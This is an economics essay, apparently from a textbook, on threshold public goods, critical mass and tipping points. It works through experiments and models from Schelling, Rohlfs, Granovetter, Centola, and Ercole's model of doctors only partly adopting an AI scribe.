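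If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone gives 15, a player who withholds one token saves €0.50 and loses more than €15. With the widest range, one more token prevents the loss only if the threshold is exactly the new total, a 1 in 101 chance. The token is worth about €0.15 in reduced risk and €0.05 in direct return to the giver, much less than the €0.50 it costs. Cooperation is therefore no longer an equilibrium, although the group would still gain from it. With the narrow range, a token reduces the risk by 1 in 21, which is worth about €0.71, so players can still have good reason to give 16 each.

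In other groups, every member had to reach the threshold individually, and the whole group failed if even one fell short. Economists call this a weakest-link rule. The threshold was either 15 tokens or an unknown number, from 14 to 16 or from 10 to 20. All players first made non-binding pledges, and the table gives the average chance of success afterwards.

| Threshold per person | Contributions added together | Weakest-link rule |
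|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60% | 90% |
| 14 to 16 | 74% | 46% |
| 10 to 20 | 50% | 15% |

When contributions were added together, uncertainty made no clear difference, contrary to both the theory and Barrett and Dannenberg's results. With only ten groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but not a fall from 80% to 10%. Carlsson and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the disagreement. Their players mostly kept their pledges, while Barrett and Dannenberg's didn't. Barrett and Dannenberg also began with five practice rounds, in which players saw how others behaved. Carlsson and colleagues couldn't determine which difference mattered, or why practice rounds should matter so much.

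Under the weakest-link rule, uncertainty about the threshold did great damage even though cooperation remained an equilibrium. With the widest range of possible thresholds, players had eleven cooperative equilibria instead of one, because everyone giving the same number of tokens is an equilibrium at every level from 10 to 20. On average they contributed about as much as when they knew the threshold, but their contributions varied more. The share giving fewer than 15 tokens rose from 1% with a known threshold to 17% with the widest range, including 5% who gave nothing. In four groups out of ten, somebody gave fewer than 10 tokens, so the group was certain to fail whatever the other nine members gave.

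Before anyone made pledges, groups succeeded 30% of the time under either rule when the threshold was known. With the widest range of possible thresholds, their average chance of success was 37% when contributions added up and 2% under the weakest-link rule.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) summarizes the climate experiments as showing that groups can meet a known threshold but that coordination collapses when the threshold is uncertain. Results from Carlsson and colleagues show that this claim is too broad when contributions are summed. The article also reports that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold, which fits the finding that thresholds raise contributions even where they don't raise payoffs.

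### Paying to learn the threshold

People who don't know how much a project needs can often find out more, for instance by hiring a consultant. Stangenberg and Xu (2025), in *You Know, So I Know!*, studied pairs of players who each had 10 units and could contribute 0, 5 or 10. The threshold was equally likely to be 10 or 20. If the pair reached it, each player received 15. If not, they lost what they had contributed.

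Without more information, both players giving 5 is an equilibrium, which is enough half the time and leaves each with 12.5 on average. Both giving nothing and keeping their 10 is also an equilibrium. If both gave 10, they would always succeed and end with 15 each, but either could then average 17.5 by giving nothing instead. In practice, the pairs succeeded only 27% of the time.

Success rose to 39% when players could buy a private signal about the threshold that was right 90% of the time. It rose to 50% when each player could also see whether the other had bought a signal, though not what the signal was. The share of players who bought a signal was 63% when purchases were private and 71% when they were visible, a difference that could be due to chance.

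Most of the second improvement came from pairs in which both players bought a signal. These pairs succeeded 54% of the time when purchases were private and 69% when they were visible. Players tended to give more if they saw that their partner had bought a signal and less if they saw that their partner hadn't. Visible purchases therefore reduced strategic uncertainty, the doubt about what the other player would do, even though they gave no information about the threshold.

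### Fining the lowest contributor

An enforcer can deal with free riding by fining people who contribute too little. In *The Hired Gun Mechanism*, Andreoni and Gee (2011) point out that small organisations often leave this job to one person, such as a team captain or building superintendent. This "hired gun" needs to punish only the lowest contributor, and just enough that the person would rather have been second lowest.

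Suppose each farm must pay 1.2 towards the levee, and nine do so while the tenth pays 0.7. A fine of slightly more than 0.5 would exceed what the tenth farm saved. If several farms paid too little, each would want to pay slightly more than the lowest of them, which would push them all towards 1.2, where the enforcer would fine nobody.

Andreoni and Gee (2014), in *Gunning for efficiency with third party enforcement in threshold public goods*, tested two versions of the scheme in a threshold game. In one, the fines eliminated the inefficient equilibria but left many ways of sharing the cost. Groups did only slightly better than without fines, and the improvement could have been due to chance. In the other, the fines left a single equilibrium, with one division of the cost. After one round, every participant was contributing the amount that equilibrium required.

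If free riding had been the only serious obstacle, the first version should have helped much more than it did. Its fines ruled out the inefficient outcomes, but people still didn't know how much each of them should pay. This is consistent with the near misses in the other experiments, where groups often contributed about enough in total and still failed.

The second version both settled each person's share and fined anybody who paid less, so Andreoni and Gee's comparison can't separate these two effects or show that free riding is harmless. Van de Kragt and colleagues' talking groups come closer to separating them, since they succeeded every time by agreeing who would pay, but those groups were small. In a larger group, someone is more likely to ignore the agreement, and that person is harder to notice. The hired gun could deal with such a person if the group can measure contributions, collect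 fines and agree beforehand on what each member owes.

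## When only those who join benefit: critical mass and tipping

The radio network needs no fines, because a farm that stays off it can't free-ride. The farms' only difficulty is getting the network started.

Schelling's 1973 article shows how to draw an adoption game like this as two lines. The horizontal axis gives the number of other people who join, and the vertical axis gives one person's payoff. One line shows the payoff from joining and the other the payoff from staying out. People want to join where the joining line is higher and to leave where it is lower.

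For the radio, the staying-out line is flat at 0. The joining line is at −2 when up to four others have joined and at 8 when five or more have. Nobody joining and everybody joining are both stable because the joining line is below the staying-out line at the left end and above it at the right end. The lines cross between four and five others, at the critical mass, the level of adoption above which adoption grows by itself and below which it shrinks.

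Suppose the farms pay the 2 as a yearly fee and can join or leave each year. If five farms are on the network, each has only four others to talk to and would save 2 by leaving. A farm outside would have five others to talk to and would gain 8 by joining. The network is secure if an outside farm joins before any member leaves, but it starts to collapse if a member leaves first.

### Critical mass and the threshold

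The radio's critical mass is almost the same as its threshold because the whole benefit arrives at once. Now suppose the radios work between any two farms, and each other member is worth 0.6 a year to a farm. The benefit appears as soon as two farms join, so the threshold is two. But a member with three others to talk to gets 1.8 for a fee of 2, and needs a fourth to come out ahead. A network of three farms would dissolve even though its radios worked. A network of five would grow to ten, and each farm would then earn 3.4. If the fee fell to 1, a member would need only two others to come out ahead, but the threshold would still be two farms.

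Critical mass can also be lower than the threshold. If farms expect their neighbours to follow, a few early members may be enough to start growth before anyone benefits. If every farm is confident that the rest will join, the network needs no early members.

### Rohlfs and the telephone

Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system, worked out the critical mass for a large population whose members value a service differently. In *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service* (1974), he started from the fact that a subscriber gets more out of a telephone as other people get one. As a result, the same price can be compatible with several numbers of subscribers. Schmalensee (2011), who sets out the model in *Jeffrey Rohlfs’ 1974 Model of Facebook*, reports that Rohlfs’ main example was a new video service.

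In the simplest version, the amount a person will pay is *w* × *f*. Here *f* is the share of the population that subscribes, and *w* is what that person would pay if everybody subscribed. Rohlfs assumed that *w* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a price *p*, a person subscribes if *w* is at least *p*/*f*, so the share of people who want to subscribe is

1 − *p*/*f*

The number of subscribers settles where this share equals *f*. Having no subscribers is also always an equilibrium, because a telephone is useless if nobody else has one.

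| Price | Low equilibrium (unstable) | High equilibrium (stable) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.16 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.21 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.24 | 40% | 60% |
| above 0.25 | none | none |

The low equilibrium is the critical mass. At a price of 0.16, if 25% of people subscribe, 36% want to. Once they have joined, 56% want to, then 71%, and so on towards 80%. If only 18% subscribe at first, 11% want to stay, and once the others leave, nobody does. Because the critical mass is well below 80%, an established network could lose more than half of its subscribers and still recover.

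At prices above 0.25 no network can survive, even though three quarters of the population would pay more than 0.25 if everybody subscribed. The people who value the service least leave first, which makes it less useful to the next group, who then leave too. The decline can be gradual at first. At a price of 0.26, a network that begins with everyone on it falls to 74%, 65% and 60%, stays near half for several rounds, and then drops to zero.

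Economists don't all mean the same thing by critical mass. *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications* (Economides and Himmelberg, 1994) uses the term for the smallest network that can be sustained in equilibrium, while others use it for the number of people needed to launch a network. In Rohlfs's example, every stable network includes at least half the population, but at a price of 0.09, a tenth of the population is enough to launch one. Confusing the two figures would make a launch seem to need five times as many people as it does.

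Even a good product needs a critical mass of users. Dong and Wu (2026), in *Building a Sovereign Benchmark*, apply the same reasoning to banks and dealers that use a particular government's bonds as their standard collateral. Each has to maintain systems for valuing and settling the bonds, which is worthwhile only if enough others accept the bonds too. A network of users can sustain itself only if the bonds are above a certain quality, and even then a network that is too small shrinks to nothing. An established bond may therefore remain the standard when an identical new one could never become it.

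Rohlfs could ignore expectations because telephone customers at the time rented their equipment and could give it up whenever they liked. They only needed to consider how many people already had a telephone. As Schmalensee points out, someone buying an early fax machine had to guess how many others would buy one later, so critical mass in such a market depends partly on what buyers expect.

It can also matter who joins. Suppose there are two pairs of people, and each person wants to talk only to their partner. At a low enough price there are four equilibria: nobody subscribes, only the first pair does, only the second pair does, or both do. If there are two subscribers but they come from different pairs, neither has anyone to call, and both will leave. Schmalensee suggests that Facebook's early launches at individual universities worked so well because students mostly cared whether people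 at their own university had joined.

### Why averages predict so little

Rohlfs's subscribers differ in how much they value a telephone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter allowed for differences of any kind, including courage, politeness and wealth. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes each person by a personal threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. This is different from *k*, the number of people the whole group needs.

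Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter.

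Granovetter suggests that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the other. He warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of people acting at time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose thresholds are *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

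Rohlfs's formula is a special case where *F* is 1 − *p*/*f*. The process stops when the share of people acting equals the share willing to act when that many people are acting.

A perfectly even spread of thresholds may seem contrived, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. When people's thresholds are fairly similar, hardly anybody acts. As the spread widens, the number who end up acting rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2, even though the average threshold is still 25.

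The critical mass also changes with the spread of thresholds, even when the average threshold stays the same. With a standard deviation of 5, about 21 of the 100 people must be acting before the others follow. With a standard deviation of 10 it takes about 14 people, and with 12 it takes about nine. Above 12.2, no initial push is needed.

Chance alone can produce very different outcomes. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a city where each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. There is a 37% chance that a crowd contains nobody who will riot alone, and a 14% chance that it contains exactly one such person but nobody willing to be second. More than half of all crowds therefore end with one rioter or none, while others from the same city may riot on a large scale.

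Friendships also affect who joins. Suppose someone will join a riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people are rioting. This person knows 20 of the crowd, 15 of whom have joined. If each friend counts twice, the rioters seem to make up 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. In Granovetter's simulations, however, adding friendships to the crowd that would otherwise all have rioted usually left a single rioter, because the riot could spread only if each person who joined prompted the next.

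Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that, in the model, a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. If somebody who normally waits for two others sometimes joins after one, the absence of a single person no longer stops the rest from joining.

Even so, a survey showing that the average person would join if a quarter of the others did is poor evidence about whether a group will tip. A forecaster would need the whole distribution of thresholds, especially the lowest ones, and some idea of who watches whom. Failure is equally hard to interpret, because the 99 people watching the broken window may include 98 who were nearly ready to join.

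### Committed minorities

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tried to measure critical mass directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both earned money if they typed the same name and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how large the group was or saw what other pairs had chosen, but every group soon settled on one name.

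Centola and colleagues then introduced a committed minority of confederates, who always used a new name. In the five groups where they made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, most ordinary members switched, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of equal-sized groups, the minority failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point for these groups seems to lie between those figures.

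It is surprising that a quarter was enough, because neither name paid better than the other, so a sensible person should have switched only when more than half of their partners were likely to use the new one. Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people judge by their most recent meetings, about twelve in this experiment. If a quarter of the possible partners use the new name, a person has roughly a 1 in 70 chance that more than half of the last twelve did. At 15% the chance is about 1 in 1,500. A minority of a quarter therefore gains occasional converts, who make further converts more likely. Converts to a smaller minority are so rare that they switch back before others join them.

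People who remember fewer meetings are easier to convert, so the predicted critical mass is smaller for them, but it stays well below half even when people remember more than 100 meetings. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be universal. Their confederates also never wavered. Ordinary early adopters of a radio or telephone can lose patience and leave, so a quarter made up of such people might well not be enough.

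### Leaving a costly norm

Nobody in Centola's groups gained from changing the name, but Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups in which everybody would eventually gain from a change. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, randomly paired students each chose blue or green. Two students who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger for a student whose colour was rare in the group. At first everyone earned more from blue, and it became the norm. Then one student after another began to earn more from green, until all of them would have gained if the whole group had switched.

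Let *b* be the extra money from choosing the better colour, *p* the largest possible penalty and *q* the share of the group choosing green. A person who chooses green gains *b* but can expect to pay *p*(1 − 2*q*) more in penalties than one who chooses blue. The two are equal when

*q* = 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*

A student who looks only at the current round should stay with blue below this break-even share and switch above it. This share is the crossing point on Schelling's diagram, and the experimenters could move it by changing the payoffs.

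| Break-even share | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|
| 43% | 0 of 6 |
| 30%, through a larger benefit | 6 of 6 |
| 23%, through a smaller penalty | 5 of 6 |
| Set by the participants, 40% on average | 1 of 6 |

The participants who could set the penalty themselves raised it over time, apparently to avoid the losses of a transition, and this made change harder than it needed to be. They were especially likely to raise it after paying a large penalty.

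Other groups had the same 43% break-even share but received some help. When members could say in a poll which colour they preferred, five of six groups switched, although the poll changed nobody's payoffs. Four groups switched when people were told what members of other groups had come to prefer. Rewarding the earliest adopters of the winning colour produced many instigators but only three switches, perhaps because the reward offered nothing to the people who had to follow them. With only six groups for each arrangement, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the difference between no switches and five is hard to explain that way.

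Groups rarely switched without help if the break-even share was above about 35%. This figure describes how demanding a change can be before groups stop managing it unaided, and it does not mean that a 35% minority can convert everyone else. Some people still had to switch before the break-even share was reached, and most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout. These early switchers tended to tolerate risk and dislike conforming.

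The formula also shows why the two experiments' percentages can't be compared. In Centola's game, neither name was better, so *b* was zero and the break-even share was 50%. The 25% was the size of the minority that could *start* a process leading past that share.

### The Honduran villages

A far larger experiment produced a much higher figure. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) studied 2,591 people in 134 villages in western Honduras. Participants played ten rounds in anonymous groups of five from the same village. In each round, everyone received 12 lempiras (people in the region typically earn about 50 a day) and chose how much to put into a common pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally among the five.

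Papamichalis and colleagues report a critical mass of about 60% (95% confidence interval 55% to 64%). If that share of a village's players gave more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round, the village had an even chance of finishing with high contributions. Villages that started well above 60% usually ended with high contributions, and those that started well below it rarely did.

But this game had no threshold in its payoffs. Each lempira in the pool returned 0.4 to the person who gave it and 0.4 to each of the other four, whatever the total. Giving nothing was always the most profitable choice, as it is for the farms that might spray against mosquitoes, so the two lines on Schelling's diagram never cross. Any critical mass must therefore have come from the players' wish to match one another's generosity.

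The evidence for such matching is mixed. In one analysis, when the other members of a group gave one lempira more, a player gave about one lempira more in the next round. In another analysis, the effect of those earlier contributions was too small to distinguish from zero.

There are further reasons to doubt that 60% is a tipping point. The figure pools players from separate groups, who couldn't see or affect one another's contributions. The experimenters also didn't vary the share of generous players at random, so villages that started well may have had more people who were generous throughout. Contributions also fell over time, with 59% of players across all the villages giving at least 6 lempiras in the first round and 48% in the last. If a village counts as high when about half of its players still give that much, one that started at 60% would have about a 50% chance of ending high even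 if players didn't influence one another.

The 5.75 lempiras that separate high from low contributors aren't a critical mass in the usual sense either. Contributions move away from a critical mass, but players who gave less than 5.75 tended to give more in the next round, and those who gave more tended to give less. On this measure, 5.75 looks more like a stable level. Papamichalis and colleagues argue that the population drifts towards it and then splits into high and low contributors. Their data do show that people who started by giving little seldom became generous, but such persistence can exist without a tipping point.

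### Is there a universal tipping share?

The theory gives no reason to expect a single tipping point. In the simplest case, where people want to match those around them, the share they need depends on how much better the new option is. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, consider people who earn 1 from each neighbour they match on the old option and 1 + *α* from each they match on the new one. A person should switch once the share of neighbours using the new option reaches 1/(2 + *α*). That share is half if the two options are equally good, a third if the new one is worth twice as much, and a quarter if it is worth three times as much. A tipping point of 25% could therefore reflect a huge improvement, or a modest one helped by a stubborn minority that supports it.

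An average that is right for a whole population may be wrong for parts of it. Ye and colleagues show that a close-knit cluster can keep the old option no matter how many people outside it switch. When *α* is 0.5, this can happen if each member has at least three fifths of their ties inside the cluster. For example, a new messaging service could be well past its critical mass in a city and still have no users in one family.

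People may respond to whether adoption is rising as well as to its level. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports an experiment with 148 players in 20 small groups, who could see what share of their group had chosen each option in the previous round. Its model of their choices includes a tendency to repeat their last choice and a tendency to follow the trend. If people behave this way, an option at 30% and rising could be more likely to spread than one at 35% and falling.

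Some populations have no tipping point. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) compares Granovetter's model to a bundle of fibres under increasing strain. If the fibres are equally strong, the first few breaks can make the whole bundle fail, but if their strengths vary widely, they can fail a few at a time, with no single breaking point. By the same reasoning, a steadily improving product might win over a uniform population all at once and a varied one gradually.

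An organiser who aims for a borrowed percentage could therefore spend too much or stop too soon. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) finds in its threshold model that the same campaign can tip a population, barely affect it or provoke a backlash, depending on what people care about and how much adoption costs them.

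## Why an adopter captures only part of the benefit

Critical mass depends on what each person gains by joining, which is often much less than the total benefit their joining creates. Economists call the share of that benefit the adopter keeps "appropriability". The rest can go to people who never adopted, to other adopters, or to an employer or platform, and each of these losses discourages adoption in a different way.

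The sixth contributor to the levee keeps only 10 of the 100 in benefits that its contribution creates, and 40 goes to farms that paid nothing. The sixth member of the radio network keeps 10 of the 60 it creates, and the rest goes to other members.

Now suppose the farmers are tenants, and once the network works, the landlord raises each member's rent by 7. Each member then keeps only 3 of its benefit of 10. Joining is still worthwhile if enough others join, but a farmer must now be more than two-thirds sure that they will, up from one-fifth. The farmers have less to gain from taking the risk, but none of them is free riding.

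Adoption can stall when an employer keeps the gains, even if one person's choice to adopt doesn't affect anyone else's. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes a cutting technology that the researchers invented to waste less raw material and gave to randomly chosen football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Nearly all the firms stood to gain, but few had adopted it after 15 months. The researchers suspected that workers were resisting it. Firms typically paid their cutters and printers by the piece, so the workers gained nothing by saving material, and the new method slowed them down at first.

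In a second experiment, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer per firm about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they had mastered the technology. The sum was small for a firm, but adoption rose significantly. Saving material had always been worthwhile, but the payment gave the people who had to change their work a share of the gain.

### Starting the chain and finishing it

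People can supply a public good just by adopting something, even if only adopters can use it. Dybvig and Spatt (1983) developed this idea in *Adoption externalities as public goods*, with examples including telephones and standard units of measurement. Dybvig (2023), in *Multiple Equilibria*, compares adoption with bank runs. Leaving money in a bank makes little sense when everyone else is withdrawing theirs, just as buying a telephone makes little sense when no one else has one.

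Park (2003), in *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities*, explains that Dybvig and Spatt identified two public-good problems, one of which concerns how adoption starts. Early adopters may set off further adoption that benefits everyone who joins later. But they have to pay before they know whether anyone will follow, and nobody rewards them for prompting others to adopt or compensates them if adoption stalls. They will therefore adopt only if they already believe that many others will.

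The other problem remains after the chain of adoption ends. Even the best equilibrium has too few adopters, because people who decide not to join ignore the benefit that their joining would have brought to others.

Rohlfs's telephone example shows how large this loss can be. Suppose a line costs 0.16 to supply and sells for that price, and the network settles at 80% of the population. The last subscriber values the line at exactly 0.16, but their joining is worth another 0.48 to the existing subscribers, so they receive only a quarter of the total benefit. In a population of 1,000, the 200 people without a telephone would lose a total of 12 if they all subscribed, while the other 800 would gain 96. The existing subscribers could cover the newcomers' losses eight times over, but no individual subscriber has a reason to do so.

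Dybvig and Spatt proposed government schemes for both problems, of which only the one for starting the chain costs nothing when it works.

### Total and marginal effects

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, distinguish two parts of a network effect. The total effect is the benefit that one person's adoption brings to other adopters. Newcomers ignore this benefit, so the network ends up too small. The marginal effect is the increase in other people's incentive to adopt. It makes a network hard to start, because everyone has reason to wait for others to adopt first.

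In a single network, the two effects normally occur together, but elsewhere one can occur without the other. If one firm in an industry with few competitors cuts its output, rivals that have also kept their output low benefit, but they then have a reason to produce more. The total effect is present without the marginal one. The marginal effect can occur without the total one when a shop starts to accept credit cards. The shop may take customers from all its rivals, but if it takes more from those that don't accept cards, they have a stronger incentive to start. With the levee, the marginal effect depends on how many farms have already contributed, since a fifth contribution gives the remaining farms a reason to contribute and a sixth takes it away.

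The radio network's only problem is getting started, because all ten farms would gain if they all joined. A network ends up too small when some people, like 160 of the 200 without a telephone, wouldn't join even if everyone else did.

The case for enlarging a network is weaker when it has a rival. Suppose farms use two incompatible kinds of radio. A newcomer who buys the first kind benefits its users, but users of the second lose a potential contact, so the net effect on other people could be good or bad. The marginal effect is stronger, however, because each newcomer makes one network more attractive and the other less so.

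### Doctors who adopt halfway

Many technologies can be adopted partly, so people can take the private benefit without helping to produce the shared one. In *The partial adoption trap*, Ercole (2026) models this choice for doctors whose hospital introduces an AI system. The main example is an AI scribe, which listens to consultations and writes the notes. A doctor can use it just to save time on paperwork. But the hospital can treat more patients only if enough doctors also reorganise their appointments, so that the booking system and the administrative staff change with them.

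In the model, each doctor adopts fully, adopts partly or rejects the system. Effective adoption, *e*, is

*e* = *x*G + γ × *x*P

Here *x*G is the share of doctors who adopt fully and *x*P the share who adopt partly. The number γ, which is below 1, measures how much a partial adopter contributes to the change. The systemic benefit, the part that arises only from many doctors adopting, is

Φ(*e*) = *B* × σ(*e* − *e*\*)

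*B* is the largest possible benefit, *e*\* is the threshold, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the threshold. Ercole describes *B* as the total benefit, but the payoffs make sense only if *B* is the benefit per doctor, since ten doctors can't each receive half of the same total.

Doctors receive a share α of this benefit, and the organisation keeps the rest. The payoffs are:

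- full adoption: αΦ(*e*) + *b*G − *c*0
- partial adoption: *b*P − *c*P
- rejection: 0

The terms *b*G and *b*P are the private benefits of full and partial adoption, such as time saved on notes. The terms *c*0 and *c*P are their costs, with *c*0 the initial cost of full adoption. Ercole assumes that partial adoption has a larger private benefit and a lower cost. Doctors copy colleagues who are doing better, so choices with above-average payoffs spread. Full and partial adoption pay equally well when

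αΦ(*e*) = (*c*0 − *c*P) + (*b*P − *b*G)

The right-hand side is what a doctor gives up by adopting fully instead of partly. Full adoption spreads if the doctor's share of the systemic benefit is larger than this loss, and partial adoption spreads if it is smaller.

Suppose *B* is 20, *c*0 is 6, *c*P is 1, *b*P is 3 and *b*G is 1. The sacrifice is 7, and partial adoption always yields 2. If α is 0.5, full adoption yields −5 when there is no systemic benefit and 5 when the benefit is complete, so it is stable for everyone to adopt partly and also stable for everyone to adopt fully.

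The critical mass needed to tip the group lies above the threshold. At *e*\* the benefit is 10, but a doctor gets only 5 of that, less than the sacrifice of 7. The benefit has to reach 14 for a doctor's share to match the sacrifice. The exact critical mass depends on γ, *e*\* and the steepness of the curve. The table uses γ = 0.2 and *e*\* = 0.6, with the benefit rising from 12% to 88% of its maximum as effective adoption goes from 0.5 to 0.7.

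| Doctors' share, α | Payoff per doctor if all adopt fully | Share of full adopters needed to tip the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 1 | no share is enough |

Cutting the doctors' share from 1 to 0.4 raises the critical mass only moderately. If the share falls to 0.3, full adoption can't be sustained, because even the complete benefit is then worth only 6 to a doctor. Full adoption requires a share of at least 7/20, or 0.35.

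With α at 0.3, full adoption would create a net gain of 15 per doctor, compared with 2 from partial adoption, but the doctor would get only 1 of the 15 and the hospital would get 14. Each doctor therefore prefers universal partial adoption to universal full adoption, so this is not a coordination failure. The hospital could change that preference by giving each doctor slightly more than 1 extra for full adoption, as the payments to the Pakistani workers did.

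When every doctor adopts partly, an administrator who counts users would report 100% adoption, but effective adoption would be only 0.2. There would be almost no systemic benefit.

### Is it really a coordination trap?

Ercole calls the result a coordination failure, and with α at 0.5 the label fits the equations. However, the label depends on the model's assumption that only full adopters receive any of the systemic benefit, because partial adopters haven't reorganised their work to use it. This assumption makes full adoption like joining the radio network.

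If partial adopters instead received the same share, the term αΦ(*e*) would appear in both payoffs and cancel out. A doctor would then get 7 more from partial adoption than from full adoption, however many others adopted fully. If all the others adopted fully, a doctor would get 5 by doing the same and 12 by adopting partially. Full adoption would therefore not be stable, and the doctors would face the same prisoner's dilemma as the farms with mosquitoes. With these figures, partial adoption would still give a doctor 1 more even if the cost of full adoption were zero.

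In between, full adoption is stable only if partial adopters receive less than 30% as much of the systemic benefit as full adopters do. Whether that holds depends on the form the benefit takes. Extra pay for doctors who see more patients would go mainly to full adopters, so convincing doctors that their colleagues will change could be enough. Shorter waiting lists and fewer duplicate tests might make work easier for everyone in the clinic, in which case convincing doctors that their colleagues will change would give them a better reason to leave the work to those colleagues.

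### The cost ratchet

So far, we have assumed that the burden of full adoption is fixed. Ercole divides it into the effort of learning the tool, which is small for an AI scribe, and the difficulty of working differently from everyone else. A doctor who reorganises alone has to deal with a booking system built for the old timetable and with staff who treat each change as an exception. Practice doesn't remove these difficulties, but they fade once enough of the clinic has changed.

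Ercole therefore assumes that the cost falls at a steady rate while effective adoption is above the threshold and stays the same when it is below. Because the cost never rises, every period above the threshold makes the next attempt easier. If the cost falls at a rate of 10% a month, six months above the threshold reduce it from 6 to about 3.3. With α at 0.5, the share of full adopters needed then falls from 55% to 48%. With α at 0.3, full adoption becomes sustainable once the cost is below 5, which takes less than two months.

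If an attempt lasts long enough, it lowers the critical mass to the level the clinic has already reached, and adoption then grows to full on its own. Ercole concludes that organisers of pilot schemes should care more about how long a scheme stays above the threshold than how fast it expands. In this version of the model, a pilot that never reaches the threshold lowers no costs.

Ercole assumes the gain is permanent, arguing that people forget old routines. But a clinic can restore its old booking template, and staff who learned the new routine can leave. If costs rose again after a failed attempt, the next attempt could be just as hard.

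### The temptation to break a promise

A hospital may announce a generous α before the doctors adopt and then pay less once it has the gains. In Ercole's model, the organisation weighs the money it saves against the damage to its reputation, which grows faster and faster as the broken part of the promise gets larger. If *V* is the gain per doctor and Δ is the difference between the promised and the actual share, the organisation chooses Δ so that

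κ′(Δ) = *V*

The left-hand side is the extra reputational damage from breaking the promise slightly further. Suppose the damage is 50 × Δ², so that κ′(Δ) is 100 × Δ. With a gain of 20, the hospital cuts the share by Δ = 0.2. It promises 0.5 and pays 0.3, which is too little to make full adoption worthwhile. Doctors who foresee this will adopt only partly, although the hospital would be better off if it could commit to paying 0.5.

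Ercole argues that the most valuable technologies are the hardest to adopt fully. A larger benefit should by itself make full adoption easier. If *B* doubled to 40 and doctors still received 0.3 of it, they would get 12, well above the sacrifice of 7. But a hospital that can choose what to pay would now cut their share from 0.5 to 0.1, leaving them with 4, less than the 6 they would get from the original technology. This happens only if breaking a promise does no more damage to the hospital's reputation when more money is involved. If the damage doubled along with the gain, doctors would still get 0.3. Ercole also assumes part of this conclusion, since in the model the technologies with the greatest systemic value are also more disruptive, need more adopters and leave doctors with a smaller share.

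An organisation that expects to deal with the same doctors again has more reason to keep its word. In Ercole's repeated version, with a reputational cost of κ per unit of broken promise, it does so if

β ≥ *V* / (*V* + κ)

where β is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. If *V* is 20 and κ is 5, β must be at least 0.8. If *V* is 40, it must be about 0.89. A manager who expects to leave within a year may not care that much about the future.

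Broken promises also work against the cost ratchet, because each attempt can lower the cost of adoption while teaching doctors to expect a smaller share of the gains. Repeated attempts therefore help only if costs fall fast enough to outweigh the loss of trust. Once trust is low, doctors don't adopt fully, so there are no gains to share and the organisation cannot show that it would share them. Ercole's most robust remedy is to fix the share in a contract that doctors can verify.

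All of this is theory, without data from hospitals. Ercole calls for measuring the threshold and how quickly costs fall, and suggests testing whether technologies with more systemic value really are adopted less deeply. The football experiment supports the narrower claim that people resist a technology when someone else keeps the gains, but it didn't involve a threshold.

### Can an owner solve the problem?

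A hospital that would gain 14 per doctor has good reason to look for a way to pay the doctors. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis make a more general version of this objection in *Network Externality* (1994). They distinguish network effects, in which the number of users affects what a product is worth, from network externalities, in which the market also fails to account for this effect. They accept that the effects are important but call the externalities "theoretically fragile and empirically undocumented".

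Some apparent benefits to other users are only transfers. If a new buyer makes a product cheaper for everyone else only by reducing the sellers' profits, the other buyers gain what the sellers lose. More importantly, somebody may own the network and profit from making it the right size. In an article published the following year, Liebowitz and Margolis modeled this with identical users and rising costs.

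Suppose that in a network of *q* thousand members, each will pay 10 + *q*, and connecting the last member costs 3*q*. If nobody owns the network and competing suppliers charge what the last connection costs, the network stops growing at 5,000 members, where the price and the cost of the last connection are both 15. An owner would expand it to 10,000 members, where each pays 20 and connecting the last one costs 30. The owner accepts the loss of 10 on that member because the larger network lets it charge the others 10 more in total. This is also the best size for society, though the owner keeps the entire gain.

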